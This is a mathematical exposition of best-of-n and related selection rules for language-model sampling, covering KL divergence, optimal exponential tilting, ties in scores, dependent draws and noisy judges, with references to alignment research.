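A sampler's win log-odds depend only on its mean rank, so in that sense they track rarity under any selection rule. But people who study selection from language models usually report the KL divergence, which measures how far the sampler's whole distribution has moved from the reference. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is about one nat less than the log-odds. The difference varies between selection rules, but with continuous scores the log-odds are always less than the KL divergence plus one nat.

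### The KL divergence of best-of-n

To calculate the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, we divide the probability that the sampler gives an outcome by the probability that the reference gives it, take the natural logarithm, and average over the sampler's own draws. Suppose a sampler returns ball 9 or ball 10 from the urn of ten, each with probability 1/2. The reference gives each of them probability 1/10, so both are five times as likely under the sampler, and the KL divergence is ln 5, or 1.609 nats. The KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

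Beirami and colleagues explain that a small KL divergence is desirable because it implies that the language model has largely kept the reference's capabilities. Researchers therefore tend to weigh a gain in win rate against the KL divergence needed to achieve it.

When scores are continuous, the quantile of a reference draw is uniform, so a sampler whose quantile has density g(u) has a KL divergence of

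$$\int_0^1 g(u)\ln g(u)\,du.$$

For best-of-n, g(u) = n uⁿ⁻¹, and its logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln u. We only need the average of ln u over the kept draws. For a single reference draw, −ln u has the same exponential distribution as the lifetimes of the light bulbs used earlier to find the expected rarity. The best draw has the smallest of n such values, and the average time until the first of n bulbs burns out is 1/n. The average of ln u is therefore −1/n, and the KL divergence is

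$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For the best of 100 draws, the KL divergence is 4.605 − 0.99 = 3.615 nats. The log-odds exceed the KL divergence by (n − 1)/n, which is half a nat for n = 2 and approaches one nat as n grows. Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula for the KL divergence, log n − (n − 1)/n, is only an upper bound when outcomes are discrete.

### Threshold selection

*Threshold selection* redraws until an outcome falls in the top fraction q of the reference sampler's outcomes. Each acceptable outcome becomes 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference sampler, so the KL divergence is ln(1/q). This is also the rarity of an outcome at the threshold.

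The win probability is 1 − q/2, as in the earlier case of drawing only from the top 1/M. The odds are therefore 2/q − 1 to 1, which gives log-odds of

$$\ln\frac1q + \ln(2-q).$$

For small q, the second term is close to ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so using the log-odds to estimate the rarity of the threshold overestimates it by almost exactly one bit. The sampler that returns ball 9 or ball 10 has q = 0.2. Its odds are 9 to 1, its log-odds are 2.197, and its KL divergence is 1.609. If a second selector then keeps only the top half of what the first accepts, the divergences add exactly, for a total of ln 10.

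With an average of N draws, threshold selection gives win odds of 2N − 1 to 1, compared with N to 1 for the best of N. For example, with q = 0.2 it takes five draws on average and reaches odds of 9 to 1, while the best of five reaches 5 to 1. However, the threshold has to be known in advance, and an unlucky run can take many more draws than average.

Best-of-n has higher win odds than threshold selection at the same KL divergence. The best of 100 has a divergence of 3.615 nats and odds of 100 to 1, while a threshold selector with the same divergence takes the top 2.7% of outcomes and has odds of 73 to 1. Beirami and colleagues also find that best-of-n raises the reward more for a given KL divergence, but that threshold selection raises it more for a given amount of computation.

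### The optimal trade-off

The rule with the least KL divergence for a given win probability is *exponential tilting* of the quantile, which multiplies the reference density by a factor proportional to e^(cu). The constant c sets the strength of the selection. When c is zero, the tilt leaves the reference unchanged, and when c is 10, it favors the best outcome over the worst by a factor of about 22,000. The tilted density is t(u) = e^(cu)/Z, where Z = (eᶜ − 1)/c makes the total probability 1. Its win probability is

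$$w = \frac{1}{1-e^{-c}} - \frac1c.$$

To see why no other rule does better, take any sampler with quantile density g and win probability w. The average quantile of its outcomes is w, so the average of ln t(u) over its draws is cw − ln Z. We can therefore split its KL divergence into two parts:

$$\int_0^1 g\ln g\,du = \int_0^1 g\ln\frac{g}{t}\,du + \big(cw - \ln Z\big).$$

The integral on the right is the KL divergence of the sampler from the tilt, so it can't be negative and is zero only if the sampler is the tilt. The part in brackets is the same for every sampler with win probability w. If we choose c so that the tilt also wins with probability w, the tilt has a smaller KL divergence from the reference than any other sampler with that win probability.

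Gui and colleagues prove this for language models with continuous rewards. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) considers the broader problem of improving the best of k responses instead of a single one, and obtains the same tilt in the simplest case.

The table gives the KL divergence, in nats, that each rule needs to reach a given win probability.

| Win probability | Log-odds | Threshold selection | Best-of-n | Optimal tilt |
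|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66.7% | 0.693 | 0.405 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 1.609 | 1.308 | 1.303 |
| 99% | 4.595 | 3.912 | 3.605 | 3.605 |
| 99.9% | 6.907 | 6.215 | 5.908 | 5.908 |

At a win probability of 90%, KL divergence is only 0.006 nats higher for the best of nine draws than for the optimal tilt, but 0.31 nats higher for accepting the top 20%. Further down the table, best-of-n and the tilt agree to three decimal places, while threshold selection still has a higher divergence.

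Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-n is "essentially optimal" in its trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. They prove exact formulas for best-of-n and for the tilt, and base this conclusion on a comparison of the two curves. At the same KL divergence, the win rates differ most at n = 2, by less than one percentage point. By their formulas, the best of two draws wins 66.7% of the time, and a tilt with the same divergence wins 67.6%.

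Like their n/(n + 1) formula, the comparison assumes continuous rewards with no ties. They defend continuity by arguing that a language model usually has a vast number of possible responses, each with a very low probability. They also show that the error from this assumption vanishes as the probability of the most likely response goes to zero. The assumption seems reasonable for an essay but not for a question with a one-word answer.

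The two rules are so similar because the density of best-of-n is nearly exponential at small ranks, where almost all the kept draws fall when n is large. The density at rank r is n(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹, and when r is small, (1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ is close to e^(−(n−1)r).

Randomizing the number of draws gets even closer to the tilt. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose Best-of-Poisson, which takes one draw, plus a number of extra draws that is Poisson-distributed with mean μ, and keeps the best. The probability that all the extra draws fall below quantile u is e^(μ(u−1)), which is exponential in u. The rule's KL divergence is never more than 0.007 nats above that of a tilt with the same win probability. Winning 90% of the time takes just under ten draws on average and gives a KL divergence of 1.303 nats. Unlike an exact tilt, the rule doesn't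 require knowing the quantile of any draw.

### Tilting the raw score

Most alignment researchers have in mind a different tilt, which multiplies the reference density by e^(βs), where s is the raw score and β is a constant. This tilt is the solution to the standard training objective, the average score minus a multiple of the KL divergence. It gives the best trade-off between average score and KL divergence, but not in general between win rate and KL divergence. It also depends on the shape of the score distribution and may not exist. For the heavy-tailed source described earlier, whose scores exceed s with probability 1/s, the average of e^(βs) is infinite for every positive β.

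*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) points out that best-of-n is also an exponential tilt, but of the logarithm of the quantile. This is because n uⁿ⁻¹ equals exp(ln n + (n − 1) ln u). Best-of-n therefore matches a tilt of the raw score exactly if the score is a constant plus a positive multiple of ln u. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this is the only such case, assuming scores never tie. One example is a score equal to minus an exponentially distributed waiting time.

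Best-of-n and the tilt of the raw score can still be close for long outputs. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) considers a response made of m independent tokens, where each token contributes separately to the score and the number of draws grows exponentially with m. Best-of-n then approaches the tilt as m grows. Balasundaram and Rameshwar extend the result to sequences in which each token depends on recent ones, and show that the KL divergence between the two distributions, divided by m, goes to zero. This is a weak kind of closeness, since the total divergence over the response could still be large.

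### From log-odds to KL divergence, and back

The decomposition used to prove that the tilt is optimal holds for any positive c, so every sampler's KL divergence is at least cw − ln Z, whichever c we choose. A convenient choice is $c = 1/\bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the sampler's mean rank. Since $w = 1 - \bar r$, the first term is c − 1. The second, ln Z, is less than c − ln c. Subtracting gives

$$\text{KL} \;>\; \ln c - 1 \;=\; -\ln\bar r - 1 \;>\; \ln\frac{w}{1-w} - 1.$$

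High log-odds therefore require a large KL divergence. A sampler that beats the reference with odds of a million to one must have a divergence above 12.8 nats, whatever its selection rule. The divergence of best-of-n exceeds the middle bound, $-\ln\bar r - 1$, by 1/n − ln(1 + 1/n), which is less than 1/(2n²). For n = 100, the excess is under 0.00005 nats, so we can confirm that best-of-n is nearly optimal without comparing any curves.

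A large KL divergence from the reference sampler does not imply high win odds. Suppose the reference sampler has a trillion equally likely outcomes and another sampler always returns the same one, ranked in the middle. Its KL divergence from the reference is ln 10¹², or 27.6 nats, but its odds of winning are even. A sampler that always returns the worst outcome has the same divergence and almost never wins. With continuous scores, always returning a single outcome makes the divergence infinite.

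Occasional failures can keep the log-odds low even when a large KL divergence comes from selecting good outcomes, as they did for samplers with a high expected rarity. For example, a sampler that returns an outcome from the top millionth 99% of the time and a reference draw the other 1% has a KL divergence of about 13.6 nats but log-odds of only 5.3.

A measured KL divergence therefore limits how large the log-odds can be, but we can't use it to estimate them unless we know the selection rule. Gui and colleagues warn that models with the same KL divergence can behave in radically different ways. In their experiments, response length varied greatly between models in ways the estimated divergence did not reflect.

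### An open conjecture about best-of-n

Since best-of-n has odds of n to 1, we can replace n with w/(1 − w) in the formula for its KL divergence. This gives

$$\text{KL} = \ln\frac{w}{1-w} + \frac1w - 2.$$

The first term is the win log-odds. At a win probability of 90%, the formula gives 2.197 + 1.111 − 2 = 1.308 nats, as in the table.

This is an equality when scores are continuous. Conjecture 7.2 in Beirami and colleagues' paper is that with discrete outcomes, the KL divergence of best-of-n is never less than the right-hand side, which would mean that best-of-n never gets a higher win rate for its divergence than it does in the continuous case. Repeated outcomes reduce both the divergence and the win rate, so the conjecture holds only if the win rate falls by enough to compensate. For example, if there are two equally likely outcomes, the best of two draws wins 62.5% of the time with a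 divergence of 0.131 nats. The right-hand side is 0.111 nats for that win rate, so the conjecture holds in this case.

Beirami and colleagues prove only a looser bound, and no proof of the conjecture seems to have appeared by October 2026. But a counterexample could beat the conjectured win rate only slightly. Breaking ties with an independent random number attached to each outcome makes the scores continuous without changing the win probability or the KL divergence. The optimal tilt's curve is therefore an upper limit for discrete outcomes too, and at any given divergence it is less than one percentage point above the conjectured curve.

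## Ties between scores

If two draws can have the same score, the best of n draws no longer has odds of exactly n to 1. With half credit for ties, its win probability is at most n/(n + 1), and it can be much lower on a coarse scale such as pass or fail. The odds also depend heavily on how we count ties.

### The upper bound

We can see how ties lower the odds by arranging the possible scores in order along the quantile scale from 0 to 1, giving each score a segment as long as its probability. If 30% of draws pass a test, failing takes up the segment from 0 to 0.7 and passing the segment from 0.7 to 1.

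Suppose the opponent's fresh draw falls in the segment from a to b. With probability aⁿ, all n of the player's draws score lower and the player loses. With probability bⁿ, none of them scores higher, so the probability of a tie is bⁿ − aⁿ. Adding half the ties to the losses gives (aⁿ + bⁿ)/2. We then average over the segments, each of which the opponent hits with probability b − a:

$$1 - w = \sum (b-a)\,\frac{a^n+b^n}{2}.$$

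This is the trapezoidal rule, which estimates the area under a curve by joining points on it with straight lines. The curve here is uⁿ, and the exact area under it is 1/(n + 1), the probability of losing when there are no ties. For n of 2 or more, the curve bends upwards, so the straight lines lie above it and ties make the player lose more often. This proves that the probability of winning is at most n/(n + 1), a bound that Beirami and colleagues reach by a different calculation.

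They also limit how far the win probability can fall below n/(n + 1). The gap is at most (n − 1)/2 times the probability that two independent draws have the same score. If no score has a probability above δ, the gap is therefore at most (n − 1)δ/2. Their lower limit on the gap depends only on ε, the probability of the top score, and simplifies to

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\big(1+(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)}{2} - \frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n+1}}{n+1}.$$

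This is the error of the trapezoidal rule in the top segment alone. As n grows, the gap approaches ε/2, because the player almost always has the top score and loses only half of the ties with an opponent who also has it. The log-odds therefore level off at ln((2 − ε)/ε).

### Pass or fail

Suppose there are only two scores, and a draw from the reference sampler passes with probability p. The best of n draws fails only if every draw fails, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A pass beats a fresh draw with probability 1 − p/2, and a fail beats it with probability (1 − p)/2, counting half the ties in both cases. The overall win probability is

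$$w = 1 - \frac{p}{2} - \frac{(1-p)^n}{2}.$$

When p = 1/2, the win probability approaches 3/4 as the number of draws grows, so the odds approach 3 to 1. Ten draws already give odds of 2.99 to 1, and no number of draws can give log-odds above ln 3, or about 1.099 nats.

Ties also matter well below this ceiling. If only 1% of draws pass, the ceiling is 199 to 1, but the best of ten draws has odds of just 1.19 to 1, because both players usually fail. The best of 100 has odds of 4.3 to 1, and the best of 1,000 has odds of 198 to 1. So the odds for the best of n are far below n to 1 both when nearly every match is a tie between failures and when the player is close to the ceiling.

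Counting a tie as half a win can raise the log-odds above the rarity, as with ball 9 in the urn. When p = 1/2, a pass has rank 1/2 and rarity ln 2, but a sampler that always passes has log-odds of ln 3. The link between log-odds and rank still holds if we use the *mid-rank*, a common definition in statistics that counts only half of the ties. A pass has mid-rank 1/4. The average mid-rank is exactly the probability of losing with half credit for ties, so minus its logarithm is again ln(1 + odds), here ln 4. The mid-rank is never less than half the rank, so under the original definition the log-odds can exceed the expected rarity, but by less than one bit.

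### Ways of counting a tie

How we count ties can matter more than the number of draws. The table gives the odds of best-of-n for p = 1/2 if we count each tie as half a win, count it as a loss, or discard it.

| n | Half credit | Strict wins only | Ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 0.60 | 3 |
| 5 | 2.76 | 0.94 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.99 | 1.00 | 1,023 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

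In this example, half of all matches are ties for every value of n. If only strict wins count, the win probability can't exceed 1/2. The reference sampler then has 1 to 3 odds of beating itself, and a sampler that passes every time seems no better than its opponent.

If we discard ties, the odds for the best of n draws are 2ⁿ − 1, which grow without limit as n increases. The best of 100 draws has log-odds of 69.3 nats, although half of all reference draws match the selected outcome's score. The player loses only when it fails and the opponent passes, and each extra draw halves its chance of failing. The result therefore measures how reliably the player passes and is a very poor measure of how rare a pass is.

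Discarding ties has some advantages in a pass/fail test. The odds of winning are then the player's odds of passing divided by the opponent's, which is the Bradley–Terry model with each player's odds of passing as its strength. Improvements on hard tests are also much easier to see than with half credit. When p is 1%, the best of ten draws has odds of 10.5 to 1 with ties discarded, compared with 1.19 to 1 with half credit. But half credit is the right convention for converting a match result into a rank, because it's the only one of the three for which the probability of losing always equals the average mid-rank.

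Gui and colleagues count each tie as a full win when they define the win rate, so the reference sampler in the pass/fail example has a 75% win rate against itself. They prove that n/(n + 1) lies between the win rate that counts only strict wins and the one that also counts ties. These two rates are close when ties are rare, but for the best of ten draws in this example they are 49.95% and 99.95%.

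Medical researchers face the same choice when they compare each treated patient in a trial with each control patient. They call the odds with ties discarded the *win ratio* and the odds with half credit the *win odds*. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* reports that in TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair, treated patients won 11,348 comparisons, lost 7,643 and tied 11,634. The win ratio is 1.48 and the win odds are 1.28, so giving ties half credit lowers the log-odds from 0.395 to 0.243 nats.

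The paper argues that ignoring ties overestimates the effect of treatment. That seems right if readers take the win ratio to describe all patients, but the ratio does accurately describe the comparisons that had a winner. Counting each tie as half a win always gives odds closer to even than discarding ties does. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* notes that the two methods give nearly the same result when ties are few.

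### Many equally likely outcomes

Ties do much less damage when there are many possible scores. Suppose that the reference sampler has L equally likely outcomes, all with different scores, so that a tie occurs only when both players have the same outcome. The segments on the quantile scale all have length 1/L, and the standard error formula for the trapezoidal rule says that it overestimates the area by about 1/(12L²) times the change in the curve's slope. For n of 2 or more, the slope of uⁿ rises from 0 to n. The probability of losing is therefore about

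$$\frac{1}{n+1} + \frac{n}{12L^2},$$

and its relative error is n(n + 1)/(12L²), or roughly n²/(12L²). When L is large, this is below 1% until n reaches about a third of L. The table shows what happens for L = 1,000, with the KL divergence in nats.

| n | Odds with half credit | KL formula | True KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 | 1.403 | 1.403 |
| 100 | 99.9 | 3.615 | 3.615 |
| 1,000 | 924 | 5.909 | 5.868 |
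| 10,000 | 1,999 | 8.210 | 6.907 |

Beirami and colleagues' general bound is very loose in this case. For n = 100, it allows a gap of almost 0.05, which would reduce the odds to about 16 to 1, while the true gap is less than 0.00001. The bound must hold for every possible distribution, so a large value isn't evidence that ties are causing a problem.

Repeats among the player's own draws also have little effect on the odds. With 100 draws from 1,000 outcomes, at least one repeat is more than 99% likely, yet the odds are still 99.9 to 1, because most repeats involve outcomes that the player would discard anyway. The opponent's draw matches the player's best outcome with probability 1/L, or 1 in 1,000 here, however many draws the player takes. These ties noticeably affect the odds only when n is comparable to L, because the chance of losing without ties, 1/(n + 1), is then about as small as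 1/L.

### When the KL formula fails

The formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n − 1)/n, grows without limit as n increases. With discrete outcomes, however, the true divergence levels off at ln(1/ε) once the player almost always returns the top outcome, which has probability ε under the reference sampler. In the pass/fail example with p = 1/2, the limit is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. The formula gives 3.615 nats for the best of 100 draws, more than five times the true value.

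Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two independent draws give the same outcome. They conclude that it is accurate when n²δ is much smaller than 1, where δ is the largest probability of any outcome. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 1,000 equally likely outcomes and 100 draws, n²δ is 10, but the formula is still correct to within 0.001 nats. Beirami and colleagues also prove that the error grows at least as fast as ln(nε) when n is large.

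The divergence doesn't always rise smoothly before it levels off. In one of their examples, the best of five outcomes has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. The divergence soon reaches a plateau and rises again only at around 10,000 draws, when the player begins to find the best outcome. The win odds follow the same pattern, increasing only from 7.0 to 1 at 20 draws to 7.8 to 1 at 1,000, and then climbing towards a ceiling of 19,999 to 1. Someone who stopped at 1,000 draws might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the player had reached its limit.

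The problem also arises with real language models. Beirami and colleagues tested a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model, scoring each response by its probability under the model. On prompts with little variety in their answers, such as a question about the capital of France, the formula was already well above their better upper bound at about 20 draws. They chose these prompts by hand, so the results don't show how common the error is.

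One proposed estimate needs only n and the reference model's probability of the returned response. It treats that response as if it were the best possible one, and everything below it as continuous. The estimate never exceeds the old formula. The conjecture that its average is never below the true divergence is unproven, but tens of thousands of random numerical tests support it.

The old formula overestimates the divergence for discrete outcomes, so plotting win rate against it makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is. In the pass/fail example, best-of-n reaches a win probability of nearly 75% with a divergence below ln 2, but the formula's value keeps rising with n even when extra draws change almost nothing.

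### Breaking ties at random

We can remove ties by attaching an independent random number to each draw and letting the higher number win when the scores are equal. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* combines the score and the random number to give each draw a quantile that is uniform between 0 and 1. If the same random numbers break ties both in selecting the player's draw and in deciding the match, the counting proof applies again and the odds are exactly n to 1.

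However, some of the measured distance is then luck. If every outcome has the same score, the best of 100 draws is just the one with the highest random number, and it has odds of 100 to 1 even though its outcome is no better than any other. In the pass/fail example with p = 1/2, the best of 100 has log-odds of 4.605 nats if the player keeps its random number for the match, and 1.099 nats with half credit. The difference of 3.507 nats comes from random tie-breaking. If both players get new random numbers before the match, each wins half of the ties on average, so the result is the same as with half credit.

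The proof in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* appears to confuse these two procedures. It uses the random numbers to select a draw, then treats comparing the same numbers as equivalent to half credit. For example, the proof implies that a sampler that takes 100 draws and returns a random one from the top 50 wins at least 74.0% of the time. In the pass/fail example with p = 1/2, this sampler wins only 73.0% of the time with half credit, because sometimes fewer than 50 of the draws pass. The argument is correct when scores are continuous, because the random numbers then never affect the result.

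A second score can also break ties. *Win Statistics in Observational Cancer Research* describes comparing patients first on the most important outcome, such as survival, and on the next only if they tie. Unlike a random number, the second outcome can indicate which patient did better. The resulting odds convert to a rank in the combined ordering, which may differ considerably from the rank on survival alone.

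## Draws that are not independent

Dependence between draws can lower the odds that the best of n wins, raise them, or leave them at exactly n to 1. The counting proof requires the player's n candidates and the opponent's draw to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, but it doesn't require them to be independent. The proof therefore still works if the opponent's draw is related to the candidates in the same way as they are related to each other, and fails if it is related to them differently.

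### Dependent draws with odds of n to 1

Conformal prediction, a method of putting error bounds on predictions, needs only exchangeability, as does the counting proof. In *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) call the assumption of independent draws from one distribution "stronger than necessary" for this method.

The simplest kind of dependence comes from a hidden factor that affects every draw. *Exchangeability, Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (Kuchibhotla, 2020) gives the example of independent quantities that all have the same random number added to them. Suppose a teacher marks eleven essays in one sitting, and a good mood adds the same number of marks to each. The marks are dependent, because a high mark for one essay suggests a good mood and so high marks for the others. But the mood doesn't change which essay comes top, so the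 best of ten still has 10 to 1 odds of beating the eleventh. The odds are the same even if the mood does change the order, for example by making the teacher ignore spelling, since for any given mood the eleven marks are independent draws from one distribution.

Draws can also depend on earlier draws and still be exchangeable. In Pólya's urn, which Angelopoulos and colleagues set as an exercise, we start with, say, one red and one blue marble, and return each marble we draw along with another of the same color. Each draw makes its color more likely next time, but red then blue has the same probability as blue then red, 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. According to de Finetti's theorem, any infinite exchangeable sequence behaves like draws that are independent once a shared hidden factor is fixed. Here, the factor is the long-run share of red marbles.

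The theorem doesn't hold for finite sequences, which can be exchangeable even when a high draw makes the others likely to be lower. Suppose the player takes five balls from the urn of ten without putting any back, and the opponent takes one of the remaining five. The six balls are exchangeable and can't tie, so the odds that the player's best ball beats the opponent's are exactly 5 to 1.

Dependence makes it harder to rule out ties. For independent draws, a continuous score distribution is enough to rule them out. Pfeifer (1987), in *On a Joint Strong Approximation Theorem for Record and Inter-Record Times*, points out that it isn't enough for exchangeable draws, because every draw might be a copy of the first, in which case every match is a tie even though each score has a continuous distribution.

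### Weather records and improving attempts

The opponent wins when its draw would set a record after the player's n draws, so we can use record counts to test the symmetry assumption. If the draws are exchangeable, draw n + 1 sets a record with probability 1/(n + 1). The expected number of records is the sum of these probabilities, which for 65 years of weather is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/65 = 4.76.

In *Breaking Records and Breaking Boards*, Glick compared this figure with Vancouver's rain and snow. Glick counted record highs and lows separately for each calendar month over 65 years, reading the data both forwards and backwards, and the 48 counts averaged 4.77. The same model fails for athletics, where recruitment and training have improved and records fall more often than it predicts.

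A designer who learns from each attempt tends to improve. Suppose the first attempt is an ordinary reference draw, the second is as good as the best of two, the third is as good as the best of four, and so on, with no other dependence between attempts. The best of ten attempts is then as good as the best of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 reference draws. It has odds of 1,023 to 1 against another first attempt, but only 1,023 to 1,024 against the designer's own eleventh attempt. When a process improves, the odds mean little unless we know which stage the opponent's draw comes from.

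### Copies and shared contexts

If the n candidates are copies of m distinct draws, the best candidate is the best of m, so its odds are m to 1. For example, the best of a hundred bridge designs copied from ten originals has 10 to 1 odds of beating an independent design. The odds are the same whether each original appears ten times or one appears 91 times and the others once each.

Candidates can also be partial copies because they share a context. Suppose a bridge's score is the sum of two normally distributed parts, one for the quality of the site survey and one for the design. All 100 candidates use the same survey. The opponent's bridge is based either on that survey or on a new one. The table gives the best candidate's odds of beating the opponent's bridge. The correlation is the share of the score's variance due to the survey.

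| Correlation between candidates | Odds if the opponent uses the same survey | Odds if the opponent uses a new survey |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 11.5 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.3 |

As the correlation approaches 1, the odds of winning against a new survey approach 1 to 1. The 100 candidates then amount to a single draw, because they all succeed or fail with their survey. The odds can't fall below 1 to 1, because a candidate chosen in advance would have an even chance of winning, and the best candidate is at least as good.

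The two columns of odds correspond to different ranks. The formula that equates the probability of losing with the mean rank requires the opponent's draw to be independent of the kept outcome. With a correlation of 0.99, the best candidate has a mean rank of about 43% among all bridges, but 1 in 101 among bridges based on the same survey. Both figures are correct, but the 100-to-1 odds are not evidence that the bridge is exceptional among all bridges.

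### Opponents from the candidate pool

An evaluator who already has n candidates might save effort by picking one of them at random as the opponent. The draws are then not exchangeable, because the opponent's draw duplicates one of the player's. The best candidate is compared with itself with probability 1/n and otherwise wins, assuming no other ties. If the self-comparison counts as half a win, the best candidate's win probability is 1 − 1/(2n), so its odds are 2n − 1 to 1.

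If the opponent is drawn at random from the same 100 candidates, the best candidate is sometimes compared with itself. Counting that comparison as half a win gives odds of 199 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, which overstates the log-odds by almost one bit, or about 120 Elo points. Counting it as a loss gives 99 to 1, and discarding it means that the best candidate never loses, so neither gives the right answer. The simplest remedy is to set one draw aside as the opponent before looking at any scores. The best of the other 99 then has odds of exactly 99 to 1 against it.

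Counting an outcome as part of its own comparison group is useful, however, when estimating its rarity from a small sample. If an outcome beats all 99 draws in a comparison group, the share of draws that did at least as well is zero, which would imply infinite rarity. Statisticians avoid this in permutation tests by adding the outcome to the group, so the share becomes 1 in 100. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the outcome is exchangeable with the draws, this share has at most a 5% chance of being 5% or lower, and the same holds for every other percentage.

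### Stratified draws

Dependence can also raise the odds. Suppose the player takes one candidate from each tenth of the reference distribution. The best candidate always comes from the top tenth, so its mean rank is 1/20 and it beats a fresh draw with odds of 19 to 1. With n strata, the odds are 2n − 1 to 1. The figure is the same for an opponent from the pool, but here the advantage is real because the opponent's draw is fresh. Stratification removes the 35% chance that ten independent draws would all miss the top tenth.

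No other dependence between the candidates can give better odds than stratified draws, as long as a candidate picked at random has the reference distribution and the opponent's draw is independent of them all. For any rank r, an average of nr of the n candidates rank below r, so the probability that at least one does is at most nr. Stratified draws reach this limit for every r up to 1/n, and for larger r they are certain to include such a candidate. So n dependent candidates can have any odds from 1 to 1 up to (2n − 1) to 1, and independent draws give odds about halfway between.

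Anyone who can draw from a chosen tenth of the quantile range could skip the lower nine and draw once from the top, which is the same as threshold selection with q = 1/n. But we can sometimes spread out the draws without knowing which are good. Suppose a design has one adjustable setting u, uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference sampler, and the score either always rises or always falls as u increases. Trying both u and 1 − u guarantees one candidate in the top half, even if we don't know which direction is better. The better candidate beats a reference draw with odds of 3 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 for the better of two independent draws.

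Drawing without replacement has a weaker effect of the same kind. If the player takes five different balls from the urn of ten and the opponent draws from a full urn, the player's odds are 6.5 to 1, counting each tie as half a win, compared with about 4.9 to 1 if the player put each ball back. A player who takes all ten balls has odds of 19 to 1, the highest possible with ten candidates.

### The effective number of draws

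We can summarize the effect of dependence with the *effective number of draws*, which is the best candidate's observed odds of beating an independent reference draw. This number is 10 for a hundred copies of ten originals, 19 for ten stratified draws, and 11.5 for the 100 bridges with a correlation of 0.5.

This differs from the effective sample size that statisticians use for averages. The average score of those 100 bridges is only about as precise an estimate as the average of two independent ones, but the best of the 100 does much better than the best of two. This is because the designer can still choose the best design for the shared survey.

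The effective number measures only how the sampling procedure performs against the reference sampler. If we take 100 independent random strings of ten million bits and keep the one that sounds most pleasant as music, the effective number is 100, although the string will sound like noise. It would also be 100 if we kept the string that represents the largest number. Now suppose a target has rank one in a million. A hundred independent draws hit it about once in 10,000 runs, while a hundred draws copied from ten independent originals hit it about once in 100,000. The copying reduces the effective number from 100 to 10 without changing how rare the target is.

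An effective number also does not determine the results against stronger opponents. The best of ten stratified draws has the same odds against one fresh draw as the best of 19 independent draws, but it beats the best of 19 in only 44% of matches.

### Averaging over contexts

Most evaluations combine results from many contexts. Beirami and colleagues, for example, define a win by comparing two responses to the same prompt, then average the win probability over prompts. Both responses share the prompt, so its difficulty is a harmless hidden factor. If the best of n wins with probability n/(n + 1) on every prompt, the average is also n/(n + 1), however much the prompts differ.

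The average is harder to interpret if the effective number varies. Suppose two contexts are equally common. In context A, most candidates are copies and the effective number is 9. In context B, it is 999.

| | Win probability | Odds | Log-odds (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A | 90% | 9 | 2.197 |
| Context B | 99.9% | 999 | 6.907 |
| Averaging the win probabilities | 94.95% | 18.8 | 2.934 |
| Averaging the log-odds | 98.96% | 94.8 | 4.552 |

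The two averages differ by 1.6 nats, or about 281 Elo points. Almost all the losses occur in context A, so the averaged win probability depends very little on context B. If the effective number in B rose from 999 to a million, the odds in the third row would rise only from 18.8 to 19.0.

If the player wins at least half of its matches in every context, the log-odds of the average win probability are never higher than the average log-odds, because the log-odds curve bends upwards above a win probability of 1/2. To calculate the odds from the average win probability, we add 1 to each effective number, take the harmonic mean, and subtract 1. Without adding and subtracting 1, the harmonic mean of 10 and 1,000 is 19.8.

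A few contexts where selection can't improve the outcome can therefore dominate the result. Suppose a language model always gives the same answer to 10% of prompts, so every match on them is a tie, while the best of 100 responses has odds of 100 to 1 on the other prompts. The overall odds are only 16 to 1, and more draws could never raise them above 19 to 1.

The averaged win probability is the right measure of how often the player will win in a randomly chosen context. The average log-odds seem more informative about how much selection improves the outcome in a typical context, but they require far more data. An evaluator has to estimate the log-odds separately for each context, and the estimate is infinite in any context where the player has not yet lost a match.

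## Noisy, mismatched and cyclic comparisons

Even when the draws are independent, odds of n to 1 require the judge to decide the match, without error, by the same score that selected the player's outcome. If the judge sometimes errs at random, the odds have an upper limit. If the judge uses a different score, the log-odds usually grow more slowly than ln n. If the matches follow no score, selection may not improve the odds.

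### A judge who makes random errors

Suppose the judge reverses each verdict with probability e, whatever the two outcomes are. The player then wins either by having the better outcome when the judge is right or by having the worse one when the judge is wrong. A true win probability of w becomes

$$w' = (1-e)w + e(1-w) = e + (1-2e)w.$$

For the best of n draws, w = n/(n + 1), so the observed odds are

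$$\frac{w'}{1-w'} = \frac{(1-e)n + e}{en + 1 - e}.$$

As n grows, the odds approach (1 − e)/e, so the log-odds cannot exceed ln((1 − e)/e). With an error rate of 5%, the best of 100 draws has odds of about 16 to 1, and more draws cannot raise the odds above 19 to 1.

| n | Odds, 1% errors | Odds, 5% errors | Odds, 20% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 49.8 | 16.0 | 3.9 |
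| 1,000 | 90.1 | 18.6 | 4.0 |
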